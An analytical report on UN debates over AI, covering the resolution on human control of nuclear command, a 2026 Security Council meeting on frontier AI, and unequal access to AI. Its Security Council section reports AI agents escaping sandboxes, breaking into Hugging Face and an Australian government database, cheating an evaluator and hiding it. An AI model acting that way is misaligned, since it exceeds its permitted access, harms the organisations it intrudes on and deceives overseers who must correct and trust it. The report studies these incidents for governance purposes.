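In October 2025 Mexico put forward the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. The original sponsors were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, according to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). All six belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the 2017 ban that every nuclear-armed state rejects. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, more delegations than ever were worried about this use of AI at the time. Mozambique, for instance, said that most existing safeguards date from before "the age of algorithmic warfare".

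Mexico told the committee that it had been consulting other states since July and that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new process or mechanism, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). It also said that the text had to be understood in the expectation of complete nuclear disarmament, because only the total elimination of nuclear weapons would remove the risk.

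The committee approved the draft, L.56, on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In it the Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

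### Why three powers opposed a demand they seemed to accept

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already endorsed human control over nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports that on 2 May 2024 the American official Paul Dean said autonomous AI must not make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and invited China and Russia to make the same commitment. China and the United States jointly affirmed human control that November. Resolution 80/23 of the UN General Assembly, put forward by Mexico and its partners, took note of that affirmation and of a French and British one. It urged other states to make similar declarations, as the United States had asked China and Russia to do.

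After the committee vote, the three governments explained their opposition in a joint statement delivered by France, *Explanation of vote* (2025). The only reason they gave was that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence, they reaffirmed their commitment to human control. They did not say that the demand for human control was wrong, too broad or impossible to meet.

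A difference in wording might still have mattered. China and the United States promised human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The three Western powers promised human control of, and involvement in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. If a model combined satellite and radar data and sent a president an alert of three incoming missiles, the president's decision would satisfy the first promise. On a natural reading, the second would also require an officer to help assess the alert, because the alert informs the decision.

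The Assembly applied its demand to the systems themselves, so it would cover the warning model and also, for example, software that reroutes messages when an enemy jams a channel, whether or not anyone considers the rerouting critical to a decision. For such software the Assembly's wording may go further than the Western pledge, but for warning systems the two are very close. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, said that the sponsors had not dealt with what human control specifically requires in the nuclear field, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). If the demand was as vague as Switzerland thought, the three powers could probably have claimed that they already met it.

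Other governments shared their stated reason. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland said the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. A model that recognised false alarms more reliably than today's sensors would give leaders better grounds for not responding. It might also give them more time to decide, by finishing in seconds an analysis that takes officers several minutes.

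Critics at the Nuclear Ban Forum in New York warned instead that AI could leave leaders with less time to defuse a crisis, according to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). The disagreement is about what governments would do with the minutes saved. Leaders gain time to think if governments keep their existing procedures, but the gain disappears if governments shorten those procedures or a rival's systems also become faster. In their statement, the three powers gave no example of a benefit and did not address this question.

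The text's omission of benefits is a weak reason to vote against it, because Japan had the same concern and only abstained. The rest of the joint statement suggests a broader motive. The three governments rejected new language in another resolution that linked their defence guarantees to allies with "hastening nuclear decision-making". They also denied that the doctrines and modernisation programmes of all nuclear-weapon states increase nuclear danger. Both times, they were objecting to other countries describing Western nuclear policy as a source of risk. The sponsors of L.56 were asking them to accept that a technology they may want to use is also a source of risk.

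The three governments probably also preferred a commitment they made themselves to one demanded by the Assembly. They word and interpret a national pledge themselves, and they describe the decisions it covers as "sovereign". When the Assembly demands the same thing, other states can ask whether they have complied, and the systems involved are among the most secret that any state owns. The three governments did not give this reason, but it would explain how they could restate the commitment and vote against the demand within one speech.

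Mexico made concessions to win support for the resolution, and Egypt criticized the result when it explained its vote. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost a considerable part of its ambition during the consultations, and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". It also objected to the phrase "possible risks" in the title, insisting that the risks were real.

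Commentators disagree about what the resolution achieved. RSIS regards it as a key platform for continuing dialogue between states on the human role in nuclear command. This seems generous, since Mexico had assured the committee that the text set up no process. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry between the powers, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

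The parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons ended their first review conference in New York on 4 December 2026. The 75 countries called for human control over nuclear weapons because of the risks of AI, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend the conference.

### Faulty machines and faulty decisions

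Governments debating military and nuclear AI describe some harms that begin when a machine goes wrong and others that begin when people use a working machine badly. The table sorts the main ones.

| Feared harm | What the AI system does | What people do | Where it came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading output | fails | believe it and act on it | resolution 80/23 |
| Intrusion or exploitation | fails after an attacker interferes | attack the system on purpose | resolution 80/23 |
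| Over-trust | may be right or wrong | stop checking | resolution 80/23, as "automation biases" |
| Less time to decide | works as designed | approve what they cannot properly assess | Geneva exchanges, 2026 |
| Arms race, lower threshold for conflict, spread to armed groups | works as designed | compete, attack or pass the technology on | resolution 79/239 |

Mexico's resolution deals much more with technical failure than the general resolutions on military AI, which mostly concern people's choices. In the sixth paragraph of its preamble, the Assembly expressed concern that the "inherent technical limitations" of AI could produce "hallucinations" (confident but invented answers) and other misleading results, and so contribute to an accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Assembly thus treated the technology itself as part of the danger, whereas states in the cyber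 forums had insisted that technology is neutral and that only its misuse is a concern.

That paragraph was also one of the least popular parts of the text. In the committee it received 94 votes, 21 fewer than the resolution as a whole, although fewer delegations took part in the separate vote. Switzerland abstained, arguing that malfunction and intrusion are risks of all digital systems, not of AI in particular, and that the wording might suggest that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

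Data poisoning is a risk that comes with AI, although Switzerland is right that any computer can break down or suffer an intrusion. Klare reports that experts, including former military officials, fear that data poisoning could lead to hasty or misguided launch decisions. The paragraph also misdescribes automation bias, which is a weakness of the people who use a system. The sponsors wrote of it as something that affects training data and algorithms.

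The Swiss point about direct causes is more important because it shows how much a demand for human control can achieve. If a system could launch missiles by itself, an error might lead directly to nuclear use, and requiring a person to decide would prevent this. If the system only gives warnings, an error can lead to nuclear use only if people believe the false warning. The president in the earlier example keeps full control and may still order a launch against an attack that is not happening.

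Something close to this happened without AI in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches that had not taken place. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a false alarm and reported it as one. Human control worked because he had reasons to doubt the system, including that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. An officer might find it harder to doubt a system that explains itself fluently and has been right for years. The Assembly demanded "oversight" as well as control, which could include training officers to question the system and giving them independent sources of information, but it did not specify this.

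The paragraph does not name loss of control over the AI system itself among the technical limitations. The sponsors introduced their examples with "including but not limited to", which leaves room for it, but Egypt, Switzerland, Japan and the three Western powers did not raise the possibility when they explained their votes.

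## Frontier AI before the Security Council in 2026

The Security Council had discussed AI in broad terms in 2023, 2024 and 2025. On 23 September 2026 it met on the narrower subject of frontier AI safety. France, which held the presidency that month, convened ministers under the title "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Security Council Report called it the Council's first meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Speakers in earlier debates had warned that people might lose control of AI, but in 2026 France could point to incidents.

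### The incidents behind the meeting

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting and explained his reasons a month later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for the journal Le Grand Continent. He wrote that between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models escaped an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform where developers share AI models, and took the answers to an exercise that OpenAI had set them. In separate cases, versions of Anthropic's model Claude entered a company's systems without permission. Both companies had already promised to make their models more secure.

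Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in another incident in May, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during tests. Barrot thought it would be naive to assume that governments knew about every incident.

On 7 September the British minister for AI had told Parliament about cases in which AI agents went beyond their instructions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, had reported the cases. In each one, the operators gave an agent a task, usually with some rules, and left it to decide for itself how to do the work over hours or days. The institute had also found that the length of cyber task the leading models could finish reliably doubled every five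 months from late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of this trend. Britain therefore came to the Council with direct experience of the problem, because a public body was running one of the agents that went beyond its instructions.

These incidents fit badly with the view states had agreed on in the cyber forums, that the danger of AI comes from people misusing a neutral technology. OpenAI launched the agents and set them a task, but nobody told them to break into another company. When the Global Mechanism's first plenary opened a week after the breach ended, the delegations that mentioned AI agents still treated them as tools for attackers, though perhaps few delegates knew about the breach by then.

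Another case became public on the day of the Council meeting. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached both public and non-public material, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The target was a government database of health statistics, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

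If a foreign intelligence service had done this, Australia could have publicly blamed the other government, imposed sanctions and cited the agreed norms on cyber conduct. These responses do not suit an accident at a private company in an allied country. One of the norms asks states not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts involving ICTs, but the word "knowingly" makes that norm hard to apply when no official ordered the intrusion and the company did not intend it. No rule agreed at the UN obliged OpenAI or the American government to tell Australia what had happened.

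### The Scientific Panel and its brief

Two days before the meeting, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published an assessment of the July breach. The General Assembly had created the panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. They write annual reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field, and shorter briefs on emerging issues. Their reports are meant to inform governments without prescribing policy, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The first co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Amandeep Gill, who chaired the first formal talks on autonomous weapons in 2017, coordinates the secretariat.

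China welcomed the panel from the start. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called the resolution that created it "a significant step forward in global AI governance". When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence. The vote took place months before the incidents, so it did not judge the scientists' later findings.

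*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". According to Bengio, researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the people responsible intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three occurred together in a real system in the summer of 2026. The brief covers events from May to July, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. According to the brief, no person directed the individual steps.

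This may already count as loss of control, depending on how one reads "reliably". People did stop the agents, so they had not lost the ability for good. But they did so only after days of unauthorised activity, and the agents had tried to conceal some of what they did. The panel treats the breach as a warning about one possible route to losing control, and finds that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

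The panel offers two explanations. The simpler one is that the company overlooked basic cybersecurity and its safeguards had fallen behind what its models could do. In that case, better engineering would help a great deal. The more serious one is that the way companies now train agents may give an agent aims that nobody intended, so that it knowingly breaks safety rules and hides what it has done. If so, stronger safeguards may work only until an agent can understand them and plan around them. Both explanations may be true of the same incident.

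The evidence about what happened is good. The panel used disclosures from both companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It is less clear how far the findings apply to other agents, because OpenAI was training and testing these agents on cybersecurity tasks. An agent that answers customers' letters might be less inclined and less able to break into systems. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable.

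A failure in one company's agents can cross national borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The panel therefore raises the possibility that AI safety is no longer only for companies to manage and is becoming a question of collective security, the Council's founding idea that a threat to one state concerns them all. But the panel can only advise, and its brief lists methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any.

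### What the briefers asked for

Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Council before its members spoke. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He went beyond the panel's remit by calling for international agreements on AI that is safe by design and, as Stanciuc reports, for licences for frontier AI. He also told the Council that the companies can slow down, rejecting their argument that they would if competition did not force them to move fast.

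Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. According to Reuters, he added that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei feared that people would use AI to develop biological weapons, and that developers would lose control if capabilities advanced too quickly. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make such weapons, and ways for states to check that others were complying.

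Delangue, the speaker whose company had been attacked, was the most sceptical of the others' language. He warned against fear-based accounts that describe AI in human terms, and said the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. His company had used AI to defend itself, and Reuters reports that it relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools placed more restrictions on this kind of work.

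All four wanted better reporting of incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, Altman for fast and accurate reports, Amodei for notification of incidents that matter for global security, and Delangue for companies to hand over the full records of what their agents did. The summer's events support this demand, since governments learned about them largely from the companies involved. Reporting would also burden the companies much less than licensing would. Two of the speakers ran firms whose agents had caused incidents, and Delangue's business depends on the open models he recommended. These interests are a reason to give more weight to the panel's findings than to the executives' speeches, though they do not make the warnings false.

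### What the permanent members said

France raised the risks of both loss of control and misuse. Barrot said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and set up a global mechanism to govern AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the debate. France also argued that AI makes dangerous expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

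The United Kingdom's foreign secretary, Miliband, said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must get better at preventing AI accidents. He argued that countries would gain the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place. A year earlier David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, had told the Council that the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations. Resilience means coping with AI's effects, whereas Miliband wanted governments to act on the companies that produce it.

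**The United States.** Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Russian state outlet RT also reported his view that fast development does not justify international controls. President Trump had already called AI oversight a "globalist scheme", according to a report published on the day of the meeting (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

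Chinese Ambassador Fu Cong asked for equal attention to development and security, Xinhua reports. He wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's "inherent and derived" risks, and firm action against terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs who abuse the technology. On military AI, he called for caution to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, opposed using AI weapons in indiscriminate attacks or against civilians, and said that people must always keep the power to make the final decision.

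Much of Fu's speech was about power between states. He criticised exclusive technological blocs, which he called a security problem because they split technical standards and leave systems incompatible. He also criticised pressure on countries to choose sides, and said that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He was plainly criticising the United States, though the report does not show him naming it.

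Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, said that minimising the risks of AI means first of all ensuring human control over what it does. He said that each state should decide on these controls for itself, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments.

The table shows which of four dangers each permanent member named, according to the press and, for France, Barrot's article.

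| State | Loss of control | Misuse | Concentration of power | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | yes: models acting outside their developers' limits | yes: cyber, biological and chemical expertise | not reported | not reported |
| United Kingdom | close to it: AI accidents | not reported | not reported, but wanted transparent companies | not reported |
| United States | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
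| China | possibly, as an "inherent" risk | yes: terrorists, extremists and criminals | yes, between rich and poor | yes: miscalculation, arms race, attacks on civilians |
| Russia | close to it: need for human control | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Xinhua gave Fu several paragraphs and the other members a sentence or two, so a gap in China's row would mean more than a gap in the others. China's entry on loss of control is the hardest to classify. "Inherent" risks come from the technology itself and may include an agent that escapes its limits. But Fu spoke of human control in connection with military AI, where the worry is that a machine makes a decision that belongs to a commander. Counting that sentence as a warning about runaway agents would be a mistake.

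Russia's statement is similarly ambiguous. A government can ensure human control by requiring a person to approve important steps, building a reliable off switch or keeping foreign systems out. Lepkin did not favour any of these in his reported remarks. The remarks do show that Russia accepts that AI needs controls, although it had accused the sponsors of the 2025 resolution on military AI of exaggerating the risks.

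In the American remarks, Kratsios described no danger from AI itself, only from an international response to it. The United States had taken the same position on military AI in the First Committee a year earlier. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argues that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" sets him apart even from the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. That seems right about the value of international rules, but the United States is less isolated on who should make them, since Russia also wants states to decide for themselves.

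### The elected members

The ten elected members in 2026 were Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Press coverage of the meeting focused on the briefers and the permanent members, and the elected members' positions on frontier AI are easier to trace outside the chamber.

On 31 December 2025, Denmark, Greece and France supported a joint statement on AI and international peace and security that Slovenia had initiated at the end of its term on the Council. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the four governments recognised AI's potential and acknowledged significant risks from its irresponsible use. The phrase "irresponsible use" puts the fault with the user. The statement suggests that, half a year before the breach at Hugging Face, even the European members closest to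 France were not yet treating loss of control as the main risk.

Greece, Latvia and Colombia discussed AI during the Global Mechanism's plenary in July 2026, and in November Panama was among the states that sought binding rules for autonomous weapons. These positions concern attacks on computer networks or the use of force. They show that the four governments were interested in AI risks, but not how they judged the summer's incidents.

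### Is frontier AI the Council's business?

The UN Charter gives the Council the main responsibility for keeping international peace, and France had to explain why the safety of computer programs falls under that heading. Its argument at the meeting and Barrot's article together contain six steps, although France left the first and third unstated:

1. The Council may take up any situation that could threaten international peace and security.
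2. Frontier AI makes dual-use expertise, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.
3. Some people who obtain it will use it to do harm on a scale that concerns other states.
4. AI models have also acted outside the limits that their developers set, and when they do so they are themselves a threat.
5. The developers' promises to secure their models did not prevent this.
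6. The risk is therefore serious enough for the Council to address.

France's case for a meeting was sound because it only had to meet the lower threshold, in Article 34 of the Charter. That article lets the Council investigate any situation that might lead to friction between states. Under Article 39, the Council decides for itself what counts as a threat to the peace.

France had a strong precedent on dual-use expertise. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004, obliges every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. If AI helps such groups make these weapons, it falls within a problem the Council has handled for two decades. The evidence is uneven, however. States had already agreed in the OEWG that language models lower the barriers to malicious cyber activity, but the argument about biological and chemical weapons rests more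 on what models might enable than on known attacks.

The steps about models acting on their own are newer and harder to fit into the Council's usual practice, because there is no aggressor. There is a precedent in the Council's 2014 declaration that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which nobody had caused on purpose, was a threat to international peace and security. But by then Ebola had killed more than two thousand people and was disrupting whole countries. The incidents of 2026 exposed data and systems, and governments reported no deaths and no crisis between states. France's case therefore depends on a forecast that more capable agents could do much greater damage, and the Scientific Panel declined to say how likely that was.

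The companies' broken promises are a good argument for outside supervision, but they do not show that the Security Council should provide it. A national regulator could inspect a laboratory, and a specialised agency could set standards for it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear safety. The Council has no AI inspectors and meets mainly when members request it. Its particular strength is that it can bind all states at once, but France did not ask for a binding decision at the meeting. The argument was therefore a better case for discussing AI in the Council than for making rules there.

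Kratsios' objection rested on that difference between discussing and ruling. The Center quotes the American statement, in which he spoke of dialogue "in this forum and in others". The United States sent a senior official to take part, but it objected to where such dialogue might lead. In June the American official Jacob Helberg had set out the underlying view that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity and pursue progress through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

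The American worry has some basis. Barrot wanted a global mechanism for governing AI, which was the outcome Kratsios feared. His demand that AI develop no faster than people's ability to control it could also amount to a pause, because development would have to slow down unless research on control sped up. A government that thinks speed is vital to its security has reason to resist the principle before it becomes a rule.

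Kratsios' objection is weak because the drift could not happen in the Council against American wishes, since the United States can veto any resolution there. The United States has much less protection in the General Assembly, where a majority appointed the Scientific Panel over its opposition. If it wants to keep control of the outcome, the Council is the safest UN body in which to discuss AI. The objection makes more sense as a refusal to let any UN meeting build momentum for international rules than as a warning about the Council's powers.

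Russia starts from a different premise, that people must control AI, and assigns that task to individual states. There are good reasons to do so. Unlike the UN, a government can inspect, license or fine a company on its own territory. Countries disagree about privacy, censorship and military secrecy, so they may never accept the same rules. National controls can also start at once, while a treaty would take years.

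The Australian case shows a gap in this approach. No Australian AI law, however strict, would have governed tests that an American company runs in the United States. Australia could have protected its database better, which is a kind of national control, but it could not have supervised the agent. National controls protect foreigners only when the developer's own government imposes them, and Reuters notes that Trump sees no need for new regulation specific to AI. Russia would presumably propose talks between governments, but it wants them to proceed by consensus, so the state that hosts the developer could block any result.

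Russia's insistence on talks between governments also affects who may speak. France had given the floor to three company executives, who knew more about the incidents than most of the ministers present. Russia had earlier objected to the role of non-governmental organisations in the talks on military AI. An intergovernmental process would keep companies from shaping the rules that regulate them, which is a reasonable aim, but it would also leave delegates dependent on second-hand accounts of systems that only a few firms can examine.

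China supports AI governance at the UN, but this does not settle the dispute in France's favour. Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel and asked for a global framework with broad agreement, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) likewise describes China as open to international oversight within the UN framework. These positions favour the UN as a whole, where developing countries have a large majority, and not necessarily rules made by the Security Council's fifteen members. Fu also promoted the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China initiated in Shanghai, and invited more countries to join. This Chinese-led body could support the UN's work or compete with it.

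Arguments about the Charter rarely decide such questions. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change and security that had twelve votes in the Council, arguing that the subject belonged in other UN bodies. Russia and the United States would each have to support a resolution on frontier AI or abstain, and they object for different reasons. A text that left all controls to national governments might satisfy Russia, but France would gain little from it.

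### The understanding between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that lead the development of AI, were also talking to each other. The Center on International Cooperation lists "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among that week's developments, alongside agreements among like-minded states and UN processes. Trump and Xi were due to meet in New York days after the Council session, according to Roytburg.

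A bilateral deal of this kind is compatible with what Kratsios told the Council. The United States rejected governance by a body in which many states have a say, but a deal with one rival gives third countries no say and leaves each side free to withdraw. China also gives up little, because it can share information about incidents with Washington and still maintain at the UN that the organization should be the main channel.

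The United States and China were most likely to agree on reporting AI incidents. All four briefers had asked for reporting, and a government can promise to report an accident without accepting any limit on what its companies build. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, without giving up any weapons, to notify each other of accidental or unexplained events that might involve a nuclear detonation. The aim was to prevent one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and the same danger exists with AI agents. If an agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might well assume that American intelligence had sent it.

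The understanding's usefulness will depend on what the two governments count as an incident and how quickly they learn of one. In the United States, private companies hold the facts, so Washington can warn Beijing only about what those companies disclose or its own agencies discover. Each government also has a reason to stay silent about a failure in a secret military system, where a warning might matter most. An arrangement between two states would not have helped Australia when an agent from an American company reached its database. Australia would need either a similar deal of its own or the shared mechanism that Bengio proposed.

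### After the briefing

As of 5 December 2026, the Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution or presidential statement on frontier AI, or to have held another debate on it. In the weeks before the briefing, its members had struggled to agree on language about technology even in a statement on terrorism, although they all condemn the perpetrators. They disagreed about whether the world needs common rules for frontier AI.

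Barrot wrote on 30 October that the meeting was the first step in an international effort at regulation that would take time but was "irreversible". Little in the Council's procedure makes it irreversible. The presidency rotates monthly, so each member holds it roughly every fifteen months, and the next president can choose other subjects. Denmark and Greece, which had joined France in supporting Slovenia's statement in 2025, leave the Council at the end of 2026. France can still request a meeting at any time, and further incidents would probably do more than any procedural commitment to bring the subject back.

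The United Kingdom has meanwhile turned to the G20, the group of major economies, which it will chair in 2027. All five permanent members of the Council belong to the G20, as does Australia. In a question tabled on 19 November, the member of Parliament Victoria Collins asked whether British priorities would include the cybersecurity of AI models, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. The foreign office minister Chris Elmore replied on 27 November that AI would be central to the presidency and that details would follow the group's summit in Miami (Collins and Elmore 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He spoke of addressing the most critical risks in order to "drive adoption and enable growth", which is closer to how the United States talks about AI than anything France said in the Council.

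Three days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke more bluntly, telling a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree on the principle that people must always keep control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Krasodomski, in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), thinks that Britain can use the G20 to lead on guardrails against loss of control but will need both the United States and China. The G20 cannot bind its members, so Washington has less to fear from it than from a treaty. However, it excludes most of the countries that Fu said should have a stronger voice.

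Governments may find Burnham's principle easier to agree on than to apply. Russia has already said that risk reduction starts with human control, and China wants people to keep the final decision on military AI. If the principle means that people must be able to stop any system they run, the July breach came close to violating it. If it means that a person must approve each important action, most companies that now let agents work unattended for hours would violate it every day. Governments could repeat the sentence in a G20 declaration without choosing between these meanings, as they did for years with human control over weapons.

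## Unequal access and dependence as a threat

At the Security Council's September 2026 meeting on frontier AI, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, worried about who makes AI as well as what it might do. She said developing countries must not become "mere users" of technology that others have designed, and objected to their receiving standards they had not properly helped to write, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story.

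Governments that describe unequal access to AI as a security threat argue that lacking AI, computing power or skilled staff leaves them open to attack, deception or pressure, and that the damage may spread to states connected to them. They often request development aid as well, but the argument for aid is that their people will stay poorer without it.

Speakers describe unequal access and dependence as a threat in three ways. A state may be weak, with ministries that cannot detect an intrusion or recognise a forged video. Other states may deny it technology, for example by refusing to sell it advanced chips. Or it may depend on a foreign supplier that could raise prices, pass data to the supplier's government or switch the service off. These problems have different remedies. Training helps a weak ministry, but well-trained officials who run everything on one foreign company's model still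 depend on that company.

### Weak capacity in the cyber talks

Governments have complained about weak capacity for longer in the cyber forums than in the other forums. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that India, Peru, Slovenia, South Africa, Indonesia and Egypt raised differences in capacity early in the second OEWG. In 2023, Vanuatu, Malawi and others called these differences a threat to global security in themselves. Vanuatu's government had lost the use of its computer systems for weeks in late 2022.

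Israel, Brazil, Kenya, Timor-Leste and Venezuela compared poorly defended states to the weakest link in a chain. A 2016 theft that did not involve AI shows how one weak link can expose others. Hackers broke into Bangladesh's central bank and sent payment orders in its name to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which transferred $81 million to accounts in the Philippines. The New York bank trusted orders from Bangladesh's central bank, so the thieves did not need to break into both.

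The comparison to a chain fits shared systems such as payment networks. It fits other systems less well, since breaking into a ministry in Port Vila brings an intruder hardly any closer to breaking into one in Berlin. Even in the payment case, Bangladesh bore most of the loss. Rich states therefore gain less from repairing other countries' defences than the comparison implies.

Nigeria, speaking for the African Group in 2025, described malicious cyber activity as a development problem, linking it to African states' ability to digitalise, protect public institutions and keep the public's trust. On this view, insecurity can also cause poverty, because a government that fears attacks may put off moving its services online.

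The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, had other priorities in the OEWG. Persi Paoli and colleagues cite the joint statements that Indonesia delivered for it on the militarisation of ICTs and on terrorism. Its older complaint, made in the First Committee, is that export restrictions keep peaceful technology from developing countries. China made this complaint the subject of a General Assembly resolution in December 2021, which the United States and most European states opposed.

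Kenya proposed a UN threat repository to help weaker states, but states left it out of their 2023 report. Governments would have shared technical information voluntarily and without naming culprits, which would have most helped those that cannot afford commercial warnings. China, Cuba and Nicaragua were among the states that feared the repository would become politicised. The United States supported sharing information but pointed to existing technical channels. China, which often criticises technological inequality, helped to stop a measure that might have reduced one form of it.

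### Dependence in the Security Council

African governments spoke most directly about dependence in the Council debate that South Korea organised in September 2025. According to the UN transcript of the first day, President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders control a community's data and technology. Sierra Leone's foreign minister said AI was a "visceral" subject for Africans, recalling that ships had carried Africans into slavery and gunpowder had killed them in later centuries. He objected to "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power" over everyone else.

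Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. If that is right, African governments that want to use AI widely will have to keep many of their records on machines abroad, under other countries' laws. He also refused to let the continent become a "lab rat" for new technologies, especially military ones. Pakistan said that AI must not become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly.

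None of these four governments described a supplier that had cut a country off, so they were warning about leverage that others might use. Reducing dependence can also make a country less secure. A small ministry that moves its records from a large foreign provider to its own server escapes the provider's control, but the server may be much easier to break into, so governments have to weigh the two risks.

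South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, warned that an extreme technological divide could become a "silicon curtain" worse than the Iron Curtain if nobody acted. The next day, according to the UN transcript of the resumed meeting, the foreign minister of Belarus said that the West was deliberately drawing such a curtain to gain a military advantage and push the rest of the world into neocolonialism.

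Other governments said that inequality could itself cause conflict. Costa Rica called widening digital divides a possible new source of instability and conflict. Russia argued that rich countries would gain more from automation than poor ones, which could lead to social tension and then conflict. This chain of causes is longer and less certain than the one from a weak ministry to a successful attack.

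The Maldives was more hopeful. Its foreign minister said that strength used to require a big economy, army and population, but that code and computing could now help even the smallest states become strong, provided that a global arrangement gave small islands computing power, safe models and cheap finance. António Guterres also linked computing to power, but he was concerned that few hold it. He told the General Assembly in September 2026 that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly determine the balance of power, and that this power is "highly-concentrated", according to Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*.

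### China's complaint about exclusive circles

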